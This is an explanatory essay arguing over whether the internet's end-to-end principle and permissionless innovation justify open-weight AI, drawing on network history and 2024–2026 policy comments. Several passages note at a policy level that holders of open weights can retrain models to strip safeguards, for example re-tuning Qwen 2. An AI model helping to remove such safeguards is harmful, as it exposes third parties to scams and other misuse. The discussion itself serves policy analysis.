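# The internet's end-to-end principle and permissionless innovation as an argument for open-weight AI

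## The end-to-end principle and permissionless innovation

Some people argue that AI developers should let anyone download the weights of their models, because the internet flourished when anyone could build on it without asking permission. The argument combines a 1984 engineering principle about where to put a network's functions with permissionless innovation, a policy doctrine that the American analyst Adam Thierer set out in a 2014 book of that title.

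Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A closed model stays on computers the developer controls. Outsiders can use it only through the developer's service and on the developer's terms, so the developer can refuse a customer or rule out a use. That makes the developer a gatekeeper, meaning a company or authority whose permission others need to build or offer something.

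The 1984 principle comes from a much drier problem: how to move a file between two computers without damaging it.

### Moving a file without damage

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) discusses which functions a network should perform and which it should leave to the applications that use it. It argues that some functions depend on knowledge available only to the applications at the network's end points, so the network cannot provide them in full. The network can at most provide a partial version, which may be worth having for speed. Saltzer, Reed and Clark called this the end-to-end argument, and many later writers call it the end-to-end principle.

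Their main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. Computer A reads the file off its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries the packets, and computer B puts the data back together and writes it to its own disk. Plenty can go wrong:

1. A's disk returns bad data, although the file was fine when A first stored it.
2. Software on either computer makes a mistake while copying the data.
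3. A processor or memory chip on either computer glitches during the copying.
4. The network loses a packet, alters it or delivers it twice.
5. One of the computers crashes partway through.

Even if the network's operator spends heavily to stop packets from getting lost or altered, a bad disk or a software bug can still ruin the file, so a careful file-transfer program has to do its own checking. Saltzer and colleagues proposed using a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if the contents do. Computer A stores a checksum with the file. After computer B has written its copy to disk, it reads the copy back, computes the checksum again and sends the result to A. If the two checksums don't match, the program starts the transfer over; otherwise the transfer is complete.

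The check works because B runs it on the finished copy, which only B has. A failing disk at A, a bug in B's software and a mangled packet all show up as the same mismatch. Checks inside the network can't confirm that the right file ended up on B's disk, since some of the damage can happen before the data enters the network or after it leaves. Once B makes the final check, a more reliable network reduces the number of retries but doesn't affect whether the transfer is ultimately correct.

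"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" gives an example from MIT of what happens when people forget this. One network there checked each packet on every hop between gateways, the machines that join one local network to another. Programmers who knew about these checks assumed that the network was reliable. But the data had no protection while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed along. The source code of an operating system went through that gateway many times, and some of the files were corrupted. Their owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old listings by hand.

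The exception for performance is large. If a network loses one packet in every 100, each independently, the chance that a file of *n* packets arrives whole is 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 37% for 100 packets and 0.7% for 500. A program that resends the whole file after every failure would need an average of 2.7 attempts for the 100-packet file and about 152 for the 500-packet file, which means sending some 76,000 packets to deliver 500. If the program resent only the lost packets, it would send about 505 in total. So somebody should repair losses before the final check.

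The end-to-end argument doesn't determine whether the network or the application should catch errors during a file transfer. The network can resend lost packets hop by hop, which is quick but adds overhead for every application, including those that would do better without resending. Alternatively, the file-transfer program can check the file in portions as they arrive. Saltzer and colleagues treated the choice as an engineering tradeoff that depends on the details of the system.

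Live speech would work better without the service. If a network holds up a telephone conversation to resend a damaged packet, the delay is worse than the damage, and a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it. Accuracy matters more for a recorded voice message, because a short delay does no harm and the listener cannot ask the speaker to repeat a word. The data are the same in both cases and only their use at the far end differs, which is why Saltzer and colleagues described their argument as "not an absolute rule, but rather a guideline".

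"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" qualifies the principle in its discussion of encryption, and the qualification matters when the principle is used in debates about misuse. The paper argues that an application that wants privacy should encrypt its own data, because otherwise it must trust the network with its keys, and the data are exposed between the network and the application. But an organization may also want to stop a misbehaving user from deliberately sending out secrets, and for that purpose the paper accepts that the network might encrypt everything automatically. The usual reasoning for leaving a function to the end points assumes that the people there want it to work, so it doesn't apply when the person at the end point is the threat.

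### How a rule about placement became a claim about innovation

The 1984 paper is almost entirely about correctness and efficiency. It comes closest to a theory of innovation in its conclusion, which notes that engineers often specify a network before anyone knows what applications will use it, which tempts them to "help" by building in too much. The same three authors went much further in a 1998 commentary, arguing that the experiments that led to the World Wide Web would never have happened if the internet's designers had optimized it for telephone-style connections (quoted in Lemley and Lessig, *The End of End-to-End*, 2001).

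The rule itself also changed. Van Schewick (2010), in *Generative End Hosts vs. Generative Networks*, distinguishes a narrow version from 1984 and a broad version from 1998. Under the narrow version, a network layer may perform a function if it can do so completely and correctly. The broad version adds that every user of that layer must need the function. This is far more restrictive, because it excludes functions that the network could perform well but only some applications want. Saltzer, Reed and Clark never drew attention to the change, which van Schewick thinks explains some of the confusion about the principle. In van Schewick's view, the broad version is the one that has consequences for innovation policy, because it produces a network whose owner doesn't have to change anything for a new application to run and can't favor one application over another.

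Lemley and Lessig, two law professors, turned this into a legal argument. American cable companies were starting to sell fast internet connections only to customers who also used the companies' own internet service providers. Lemley and Lessig objected that an end-to-end network has no single owner who could skew competition, whereas a cable company with that kind of control could decide which new uses of the network succeeded. Even before the company blocked anything, inventors who expected it to capture the value of their inventions might not bother to develop them.

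Lemley and Lessig themselves wrote that "we do not yet know enough" about the relationship between the design and the growth, and they argued for a presumption in favor of the existing design. The history is also disputed. In *Designed for Change*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Bennett (2009) rejected the idea that the internet had always been a "dumb pipe" and found a great deal of intelligence in the core of the network.

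The argument also has a logical difficulty, which Beck (2016) showed with a formal model in *On the Hourglass Model*. The internet has a thin shared layer in the middle, with many applications above it and many kinds of equipment below. In Beck's model, a layer that guarantees less supports fewer possible applications, because anything a programmer can build on weak guarantees will also run on stronger ones. This contradicts the common assumption that keeping the layer minimal makes more applications possible. A layer that guarantees less can, however, be implemented in more ways. If minimal design did lead to more applications in practice, it presumably did so indirectly, by letting the internet run over almost any equipment and so reach many more people.

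Jonathan Zittrain, another law professor, shifted the emphasis from the network alone to the network and personal computers together. *The Generative Internet* (Zittrain, 2006) calls a technology "generative" if large, varied and uncoordinated groups of people can use it to produce change that nobody planned. Generativity depends on how much effort the technology saves, how many tasks people can adapt it to, how easy it is to master, and how easy it is to obtain. Zittrain gives Windows as an example. Microsoft kept the operating system's code closed, but Windows was still highly generative because outsiders could write programs for it and users could install them without Microsoft's approval. In Zittrain's account, an owner can therefore keep a product's inner workings secret without controlling what others build on it.

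Zittrain thought that Lemley, Lessig and others had turned a technical argument into a rule for internet providers and then confused means with ends. If viruses frightened people into buying locked-down devices, an open network would do them little good. So he was willing to let providers screen out viruses inside the network, contrary to strict end-to-end design, if that kept personal computers open. Van Schewick replied that innovation needs both open computers and an open network, and that users can only partly work around a provider that discriminates.

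By this time, people were applying the phrase to much more than file transfers. Gillespie (2006), in *Engineering a Principle*, traced "end-to-end" from its appearance in computer science in the 1970s, when network designers used it as a description and argued over it. According to Gillespie, calling it a "principle" helped to close those disputes and made the term, polished "so as to be mobile", useful to people outside engineering, who used it in manifestos, advertising and legal arguments. Cooper and Vidan (2022), in *Making the Unaccountable Internet*, similarly criticize the internet's "origin myth", in which end-to-end design explains both the network's growth and its commitment to freedom. The myth leaves out a long and unresolved effort to account for who was using the network's resources. In 1988, Clark listed accountability last among the designers' seven secondary goals.

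The innovation claim may still be true, but it needs its own evidence. Most of that evidence concerns companies that had the power to refuse permission.

### Telephones, modems and walled gardens

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T controlled both the American telephone network and the telephones, which its customers rented. Its terms of service, as the Arizona Court of Appeals (1982) quoted them, prohibited attaching any "equipment, apparatus, circuit or device" that the telephone company had not supplied.

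The first product to break the rule successfully was the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic funnel that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear a call. Its makers sold more than 125,000 of them, according to *Battle of the Networks* (Zittrain, 2008). In 1955 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated AT&T, ruled that the company could block the funnel. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). The court saw little difference between a funnel and a cupped hand, and held that AT&T had to allow additions to the handset that didn't harm the telephone system.

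The Carterfone went further, because it connected to the network itself. Tom Carter sold two-way radios to companies with workers in the field, and his device let someone on an ordinary telephone talk to someone on a radio. AT&T told its customers not to use it, and Carter complained to the FCC. The economic historian Peter Temin recounts that Bernard Strassburg, who ran telephone regulation there, wanted AT&T to explain exactly how the device would damage the network before the agency would prohibit it. Strassburg's staff proposed a general rule that customers could attach any device for a purpose "privately beneficial to the customer and not publicly detrimental", as quoted on the website History of Computer Communications. In June 1968 the commissioners unanimously found that AT&T's restrictions had been "unreasonable, unlawful and unreasonably discriminatory" from the start, wording the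 FCC repeated in *Carterfone Stay* (1968).

Answering machines, fax machines and cordless telephones followed, as did the modem, which let a home computer send data over a telephone line. These devices were possible because a regulator had required AT&T, the network's owner, to open the network to them. Lemley and Lessig stress this against people who credit the internet to government inaction. AT&T had commercial reasons to resist. When the researcher Paul Baran proposed an early design for a network like the internet in the 1960s, one AT&T man objected to "the creation of a competitor to ourselves".

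But AT&T had some reason to worry about other people's equipment. In 1984 the programmer Tom Jennings wrote FidoNet, software that let home computers pass messages to one another by telephone at night. Some operators entered wrong numbers, and their computers called strangers every two minutes at four in the morning. Jennings and others fixed such problems as they came up.

Modems also gave rise to new gatekeepers. Online services such as CompuServe and America Online (AOL) were walled gardens, in which the operator decided which content and applications users could reach. An outside company needed CompuServe's approval to offer a new service on it. Zittrain reports that between 1984 and 1994 CompuServe grew from 100,000 subscribers to almost two million while its core functions stayed largely the same. Operators lost control over what their users could reach once ordinary Windows users could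 get onto the internet in the mid-1990s, at first through a program that an employee of a university psychology department in Tasmania had written and given away for trial. Independent websites displaced CompuServe's shopping mall, which was meant to be the only way for merchants to reach its subscribers.

CompuServe lost to the internet without anyone ordering it to open up, which makes it better evidence for open systems than Carterfone. But the contest wasn't a clean experiment, because government action affected both sides. The US government had paid for much of the internet's development and subsidized its main lines, so the open system was also the cheaper one. Both systems also depended on telephone lines that the FCC had already opened to modems.

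### Permission as a default

Lessig (2002), in *The Architecture of Innovation*, illustrates the distinction behind these cases with Einstein. Anyone may use the equation E=mc² without asking Einstein's estate, but sleeping at his old address in Princeton requires permission from the institute that controls the house. The internet's admirers see it as a resource like the equation. Niels ten Oever of the University of Amsterdam says this view is still prominent among the engineers who maintain the internet's standards, but he disagrees with it. He argues that since the internet was privatized in the 1990s, end-to-end design, permissionless innovation and openness have together made users less equal and less able to redesign the network.

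Thierer made the idea into a general doctrine for technology policy. Thierer's book defines permissionless innovation as the view that people may by default try new technologies and business models without prior approval, and that society should deal with problems as they appear, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a new technology is safe enough before it can go ahead. In practice, the two differ mostly in who carries the burden of proof and whether people can use the technology in the meantime.

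Here, the argument for open-weight AI draws on three claims about where functions belong, who may build, and when government should act. A person can accept any one of them without accepting the others.

The 1984 paper is about where functions belong in a network, and its answer doesn't depend on who owns the network. The Carterfone decision gave outsiders the right to attach their devices to a telephone system that still did most of its work in AT&T's central switches. Conversely, a company could build a network that strictly follows the end-to-end principle and then admit only the customers it liked.

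The legal scholars cared about who may build, which is also the issue in the telephone and CompuServe cases. People who agree about the value of open networks disagree sharply about when government should act. Thierer would have officials wait by default. Lemley and Lessig wanted the FCC to withhold approval from mergers that threatened end-to-end design unless it was clearly shown that innovation wouldn't suffer. This applies the precautionary principle to gatekeepers, because the network's owner bears the burden of proof before any harm has occurred.

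A government can refuse to let a developer release an AI model's weights, or the developer can choose to withhold them. Thierer's doctrine is an objection to the government's refusal. It gives outsiders no claim to weights that a company would rather not publish. Telephone users did win a similar claim against AT&T, but they needed a court and a regulator to do so.

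## The case that restricting model weights would repeat the mistakes of closed networks

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public whether the government should restrict the release of model weights. President Biden had signed an executive order the previous October that called for a report on the subject. The order was aimed at general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could do well at dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

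Many of the companies and advocacy groups that replied opposed restrictions. Their argument, pieced together from those replies and from later statements, goes roughly like this:

1. When a widely used technology is open to everyone, people whom nobody selected build things on it that its makers didn't foresee.
2. When a company controls access to the technology, it can block those people or charge them for permission.
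3. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI models. If they all keep their weights private, they become gatekeepers for whatever other people build with AI.
4. Anyone who has a model's weights can build on it without asking those companies.
5. So the government should not restrict the release of weights.

Most supporters argue for some of these steps and assume the rest. The conclusion also holds only if released weights add little danger or the government can deal with that danger in some other way.

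### How much of the argument is about the internet?

Thierer popularized the phrase "permissionless innovation", but his comment to the NTIA for the R Street Institute, a think tank, includes it only in a footnote, as the title of his book. The text of *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments* (Thierer, 2024) appeals instead to "a general freedom to innovate" and to "running code and rough consensus", a motto of the engineers who set the internet's standards. They built something that worked and adopted it once most of them broadly agreed. In Thierer's account, laws were a backstop for problems this process couldn't solve, and the trial and error made the United States the leader in digital technology. This is a claim about how people governed the internet, and whether it is true doesn't depend on where the network put its functions.

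Thierer's more practical objection was that a licensing system would shut out small developers, who couldn't afford to comply, while doing nothing about developers abroad. He pointed out that less than two months after Meta released Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, in July 2023, a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates released one about 2.5 times as large. Thierer wanted officials to go after "bad outputs and bad actors" and to favor neither open nor closed models, since nobody knows how much openness is best.

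Thierer's comment does not mention the end-to-end principle, telephone companies or walled gardens. Neither do the comments from the Open Source Initiative, the Center for Data Innovation and the Abundance Institute, which all opposed restrictions. Two other groups came closer to discussing the history of networks.

One was the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, quoted a 1999 essay in which Lessig credited the growth of the Web to public standards and argued for keeping part of cyberspace as a commons. They also borrowed Zittrain's complaint that the internet had become "appliancized", like a sealed appliance that its owner can't reprogram. But they disclaimed any "reductive one-to-one equation" between open software or models and open societies. They also thought open models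 had already measurably worsened the problem of computer-generated sexual abuse images of children.

The other was Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, which cited a precedent from the telephone industry. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) explained that AT&T's Bell System settled an antitrust case in 1956 by agreeing to license its existing patents for free. The settlement opened up 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of unexpired US patents, and the inventions that followed came mostly from small and young companies. Garcia and colleagues expected open weights to lower barriers similarly, because a newcomer could start from a finished model and skip the most expensive stage of training.

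This is good evidence for the first premise, that outsiders do useful things with a technology once they have access to it. It's weaker support for leaving AI companies alone, because the government had sued Bell to get the patents released. Garcia and colleagues also cited research finding that compulsory licensing didn't work in markets where the dominant company could shut out rivals by other means. They say the largest AI companies have such means, including computing power and large amounts of user data. Public Knowledge therefore went beyond neutrality and proposed extra oversight for companies that keep their systems closed.

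The comments contain less evidence that AI companies were already abusing their position. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) wrote that their organization, the Abundance Institute, was building tools on an open model from the French company Mistral, partly because the model was cheap and partly because the institute takes positions on AI policy that an AI company might dislike. That's a sensible reason not to depend on one supplier, but it concerns what a gatekeeper could do. They didn't report that any company had refused to serve them.

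### Open-source software

Much of the case rests on open-source software. The Open Source Initiative, a charity, maintains the standard definition, under which anyone may use, study, change and share the code. In *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024), it wrote that its definition had produced "a dynamic ecosystem based on permissionless innovation". Under the definition, a license can't discriminate against particular people or uses, so a programmer with a new idea never needs the original author's permission.

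The Open Source Initiative wanted the same for AI. Its draft definition of open-source AI included the freedom to use a system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission". The initiative acknowledged to the NTIA that its definition of open-source software doesn't fully cover AI, and that there is an "ongoing tension between something being open and being safe".

The number commenters cited most is also about software. The Open Source Initiative, Public Knowledge, the Open Technology Institute and the Abundance Institute all cited a Harvard Business School working paper that valued open-source software at more than $8 trillion and estimated that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. Chilson and Whitehair concluded that the NTIA should start from the position that open weights do more good than harm. The $8 trillion estimate is evidence that sharing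 code can be enormously valuable, but applying it to weights assumes that weights and code are alike in the ways that matter.

Public Knowledge instead compared AI models to general-purpose computers. Garcia and colleagues quoted the writer Cory Doctorow's argument that nobody knows how to build a computer that will run every program except the ones we don't like. The closest anyone can get is a computer with spyware that enforces somebody else's rules against its owner. A general-purpose AI model poses the same problem, because the broad skill with language that makes it useful also makes it able to do harm. Garcia and colleagues expected very strict requirements on such models to create new problems for privacy and free speech.

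### The encryption precedent

The commenters' closest historical parallel is encryption. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Castro (2024), in the Center for Data Innovation's comment, described how in 1991 Phil Zimmermann created and published Pretty Good Privacy, a program that let anyone encrypt files and messages. It used keys of at least 128 bits, which made it much stronger than the export rules allowed. The government investigated Zimmermann for breaking those rules and eventually dropped the case.

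Castro concluded that the controls were impractical because limiting lawful distribution didn't keep the technology from bad actors. He also considered them counterproductive because they made it harder for Americans to protect their data and for American companies to sell secure products. He thought restrictions on open models would fail in the same two ways. He too wanted the government to neither penalize nor favor open models.

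Encryption is a better parallel for the policy question than telephones or AOL. AT&T and AOL were private companies that kept outsiders off their systems, whereas Zimmermann wanted to give his program away and the government was the obstacle. The parallel also doesn't depend on any theory of network design, so a person can reject the popular history of the internet and still oppose restrictions on weights. Castro's center, for example, belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which had published Bennett's attack on that history.

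Castro's lessons apply less clearly to AI. Controls on encryption failed partly because people could get strong encryption elsewhere. Training a leading AI model takes far more money and hardware than writing an encryption program, so in 2024 a rule binding a handful of companies might have kept some abilities scarce for a while. This argument has weakened as Chinese developers have released capable models of their own. The second lesson is harder to apply for a different reason: encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, while an AI model that can find security flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

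Chilson and Whitehair also drew a legal argument from the encryption fight. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a federal court in California held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. The court compared code to the roll of a player piano, which instructs a machine and is still a form of expression. Chilson and Whitehair argued that weights are similar because they communicate information to the computer that runs the model. If courts accepted this, a restriction on publishing weights would face a constitutional obstacle, however strong the policy case for it. But the ruling was about code that a person had written, and it was Chilson and Whitehair, rather than the court, who extended it to numbers produced by training.

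Chilson and Whitehair argued that regulators should address misuse by acting on particular uses of AI, where they can identify the harm and how to fix it, instead of restricting model weights. They compared this to electricity. Power stations have their own safety rules, but nobody expects them to stop a customer from causing a house fire with a bad repair, and other laws deal with electricians, appliances and fraud. Castro observed that when bank robbers such as John Dillinger started using getaway cars, the government changed how it fought crime rather than banning cars.

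Chilson and Whitehair's reasoning is close to the end-to-end argument of 1984, although they don't mention it. They would leave control to the point of use because that's where the information is. Both arguments have an exception for cases in which the person at the end point is the threat.

### What the NTIA decided

The NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments, which disagreed with one another. The Center for AI Policy urged the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available (*NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights*, 2024). A joint letter organized by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology took a middle position, asking for policy based on clear evidence of the marginal risks of open models (the risks they add beyond those of closed models) and for remedies tailored to those risks (*Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging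 protection of openness and transparency*, 2024).

The agency published its conclusions that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found the evidence insufficient to settle either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It therefore recommended no immediate restrictions and asked the government to do three things:

- Collect evidence, by supporting research and encouraging audits and disclosure, with the option of making them compulsory.
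- Evaluate the evidence, partly by measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones.
- Act on the results if the risks grow, possibly by restricting access to models.

The NTIA said this was consistent with longstanding American policy favoring wide access to digital technology. It also acknowledged that, under its plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous ability.

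The NTIA was ambivalent about gatekeepers. In its summary, it credited open models with taking control of the market away from a few large developers. But in its chapter on competition, it judged that open weights were "unlikely to substantially impact the advanced foundation model industry", because computing power and other resources would remain scarce (NTIA). Open weights may still help the many companies that adapt existing models, but the third premise is about the few companies that can train the best ones, and the NTIA didn't expect much to change among them.

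Supporters have sometimes made the NTIA report sound more favorable to open models than it was. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) write in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that the NTIA "rebutted and questioned" claims about the risks and decided that the government should monitor open models without restricting them. They describe the immediate recommendation correctly but leave out that the NTIA listed restrictions among the steps the government might take later.

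### The argument since 2024

Ramaswamy and Perault work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also submitted a comment in 2024. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the firm told the NTIA to be wary of claims about the dangers of open models, especially from AI companies that wanted protection from competition. The firm has its own interest in open models. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), it described itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers.

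By April 2026 the firm's case had become largely about China. Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80% of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones, and that Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. They apply Thierer's phrase to AI itself, writing that openness can support a "permissionless innovation ecosystem". They also cite research estimating that switching to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved consumers $25 billion.

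They want lawmakers to punish harmful uses and to avoid bans on open models, including "bans in disguise", meaning rules that an open developer can't obey. For instance, a law might require developers to revoke a user's license, but open-source licenses are irrevocable. Another of their examples is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to the model, which is hard once strangers are running modified copies.

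Ramaswamy and Perault also want federal agencies to consider buying open tools, to fund research on them, and to give startups cheap computing power. Permissionless innovation doesn't justify any of this, and in 2024 Thierer warned officials not to favor either open or closed models. Subsidies need a different justification, such as competition with China.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, centers its argument on the history of the internet in *Owners, not renters*, a strategy with plans for 2026. Mozilla recalls that Microsoft's Internet Explorer once had 95% of the browser market, so Microsoft largely decided who could build what on the web. Firefox helped bring that share down to 55% within a few years. Mozilla also cites the open web's victory over AOL and CompuServe. It fears that AI is heading for an equivalent of AOL, only far more centralized, in which "You don't build on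 the platform; you build inside it."

Mozilla acknowledges that closed AI is ahead because it is easier to use. A developer can get a prototype working in minutes with a closed model, while the open alternatives are scattered across dozens of projects that don't fit together well. Mozilla argues that users historically chose open systems mostly because they had become the better deal, rather than out of principle, so most of its plan is to make open tools easier to use. This history supports the first three premises but offers little evidence about government restrictions, since Firefox beat Internet Explorer by attracting users and nobody had tried to ban Firefox.

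In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer also identifies a problem with focusing on weights (Krikorian, 2026). He writes that open models now do about a third of the world's AI work but earn only about 4% of the revenue. He thinks control is moving to the software wrapped around a model, which determines what the model can access, remember and do. He compares today's choice with the one developers made when they preferred the web's open standards to AOL. If he is right about where control is going, a company could become a gatekeeper even with free weights widely available, because its customers' data would be stuck in its software and their habits built around it.

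### The letter of July 2026

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" in his first post on X. Its 25 initial signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, Andreessen Horowitz and the Linux Foundation. By August 2 it had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The White House was debating how to respond to advanced Chinese models, whose makers had been accused of copying American ones, and Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) described the letter as an effort to prevent restrictions. Willison considered the worry about restrictions reasonable after the government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, off the market for part of June.

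The signatories warned Washington against over-restricting AI, comparing the risk to some people's fears in the 1980s that open-source software would be over-restricted (Fortune, 2026). Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) gives the fullest summary of their reasoning. They argued that open weights increase competition among model developers and in chips, cloud computing and applications, and keep customers from depending on one provider. They also argued that a few closed models could become single points of failure. They defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and asked for narrow legal remedies for unlawful uses of it.

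In the copy of the letter that Microsoft hosts, the signatories concede something that people making this argument often don't, that open weights carry "real and distinct risks": a developer loses control of the weights on releasing them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. This is a better argument than denying the risk, but it is mainly about cybersecurity. It works where defenders can use the same model to find and fix a flaw before attackers exploit it. The signatories would need a separate argument for dangers such as biological weapons, where having the same model as the attacker may not help the defender much.

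Many of the signatories stand to make money from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both can gain when thousands of companies run models themselves. Chilson and Whitehair predicted in 2024 that if good models became freely available, the value might move to computing, private data and customized products. The investors among the signatories fund startups that would rather not pay a closed-model company for access. These interests don't make the letter wrong, and the companies that sell closed models have an equally obvious interest on the other side.

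The signatures from companies that sell mostly closed models are harder to interpret. Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, while Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). The letter is addressed to policymakers, so a company can sign it and still keep its best weights to itself. Signing therefore goes against these companies' interests less than it might seem, which makes their support less persuasive.

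## Whether open weights resemble the open internet in design and economics

The developer of a closed model can refuse a user's request or filter the answer. In the terms of the 1984 paper "End-to-End Arguments in System Design", the developer's service corresponds to the middle of the network and its users to the end points. The filters are supposed to separate harmful uses from harmless ones, but often only the user knows what the answer is for.

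Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, make this case without mentioning networks. A scammer might ask a model for an email telling an employee that a deadline is close and that the attached file needs attention. Many legitimate work emails have similar wording. The malicious part is the attachment, which the scammer doesn't have to show the model. The only way to ensure that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails. Similarly, the network in the file-transfer example had no access to what ended up on computer B's disk.

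Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defenses where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the standard way of training language models, came to a similar view. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. He argued that nobody can guarantee such a thing will never cause harm, so "it's only possible to try to secure the use of a model". In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) proposed that lawmakers regulate the deployment of AI systems, even inside the company that trained the model, but not the release of weights. He argued that requiring developers to show that a model is safe before release would in effect ban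 open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to behave differently.

### When an end point doesn't want the function

In the file-transfer example, the users at both ends want the file to arrive intact, so it makes sense to leave the checking to their computers. A scammer who has a model's weights, however, can remove a safeguard against scams and has a reason to. Howard concedes this, adding that regulation can only define what is legal, not control what people do.

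Internet engineers had already run into this problem. *Rethinking the Design of the Internet* (Clark and Blumenthal, 2000) warned that new demands might compromise the network's original design, partly because users no longer trusted one another. *The end-to-end argument and application design*, a later paper by the same pair, noted that most examples in the 1984 paper, which Clark co-wrote, assume that the people at both ends want the same thing. A general-purpose network also helps people who want to defraud each other.

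Narayanan and Kapoor use spam as their example. Many people let a mail server in the middle of the network filter their messages, partly because a server that handles mail for thousands of people can spot the same message going to all of them, which one recipient's computer can't do. The middle therefore sometimes has more of the relevant information than the end points, and they accept that this can be true of AI as well. The developer of a closed model can look back over hundreds of requests from one account and find a pattern that no single request would reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of monitoring much easier than building safety into the model, although in 2024 developers had published little about how well it worked.

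A computer that slows down when the network is congested helps other users but gets slower service itself. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors argued that it was naive to expect commercial users to do this voluntarily, and that the network should be responsible for isolating anyone who sends too much. More generally, Moors made trust a criterion for deciding where a function should go.

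Clark and Blumenthal rewrote the end-to-end principle as a "trust-to-trust" principle, under which a function belongs wherever someone trusted by the people communicating can do it reliably. This is difficult to apply when those people disagree about whom to trust, and Clark and Blumenthal observe that the same point in the network can be an end for one actor and the middle for another.

Howard gives the example of Qwen 2 72B, an open Chinese model that answered that Taiwan had never been a country and that the detention camps for Uyghurs were a lie. Other developers retrained it in about 0.03% of the original training time. Their version called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status and described the camps in detail. The Chinese government would see those developers as misbehaving end points, while most American readers would see the original developer as the untrustworthy middle.

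The spam example supports Narayanan and Kapoor because a spam filter is a defense on the target's side. The recipient chooses the mail provider and wants its filter to work. A closed model's filter instead protects strangers from the user, and neither the user nor the strangers chose it. But targets can't always defend themselves. Clark and Blumenthal point out that only measures inside the network can stop an attack that floods it with traffic.

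A filter can be worth having even if it is incomplete. Saltzer and colleagues allowed partial measures in the middle of the network to improve performance, and accepted network-wide encryption as a precaution against misbehaving users. A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for child sexual abuse images, which a model can refuse to produce without knowing the context because they are harmful whatever the user does with them.

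The design argument is therefore a good reason to expect a developer's filters to miss many harmful uses and block some harmless ones, but it doesn't show that the world would be safer without them.

The end-to-end argument in the 1984 paper does not require open weights. A developer could satisfy it by keeping the weights private and running an unfiltered service, much as a telephone company carries calls without listening to them. Howard wants people to hold the weights themselves for a separate reason. Anyone with full access to a model can retrain it and study its inner workings, which gives them far more power than customers who can only send it requests. If AI becomes very powerful, he fears, the few companies with full access could come to dominate everyone else. His argument is about gatekeepers and does not depend on the end-to-end argument.

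### Weights, source code and protocols

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has compared the company's open Llama models to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most web servers. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) finds the comparison weaker than it sounds, mainly because Meta didn't publish the models' training data.

Programmers write and change a program as source code. Computers run a compiled version, which is hard to alter. Apple could build the core of its operating systems on earlier open-source projects because it had their source code. Somebody with only Llama 2's weights can adjust the model, but Nobel and colleagues argue that the weights aren't enough to retrain it from scratch, change its basic structure or build a rival to Llama 3. On this view, open weights are like freeware, a compiled program that its owner gives away without the source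 code. Llama's license also required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission to use the model.

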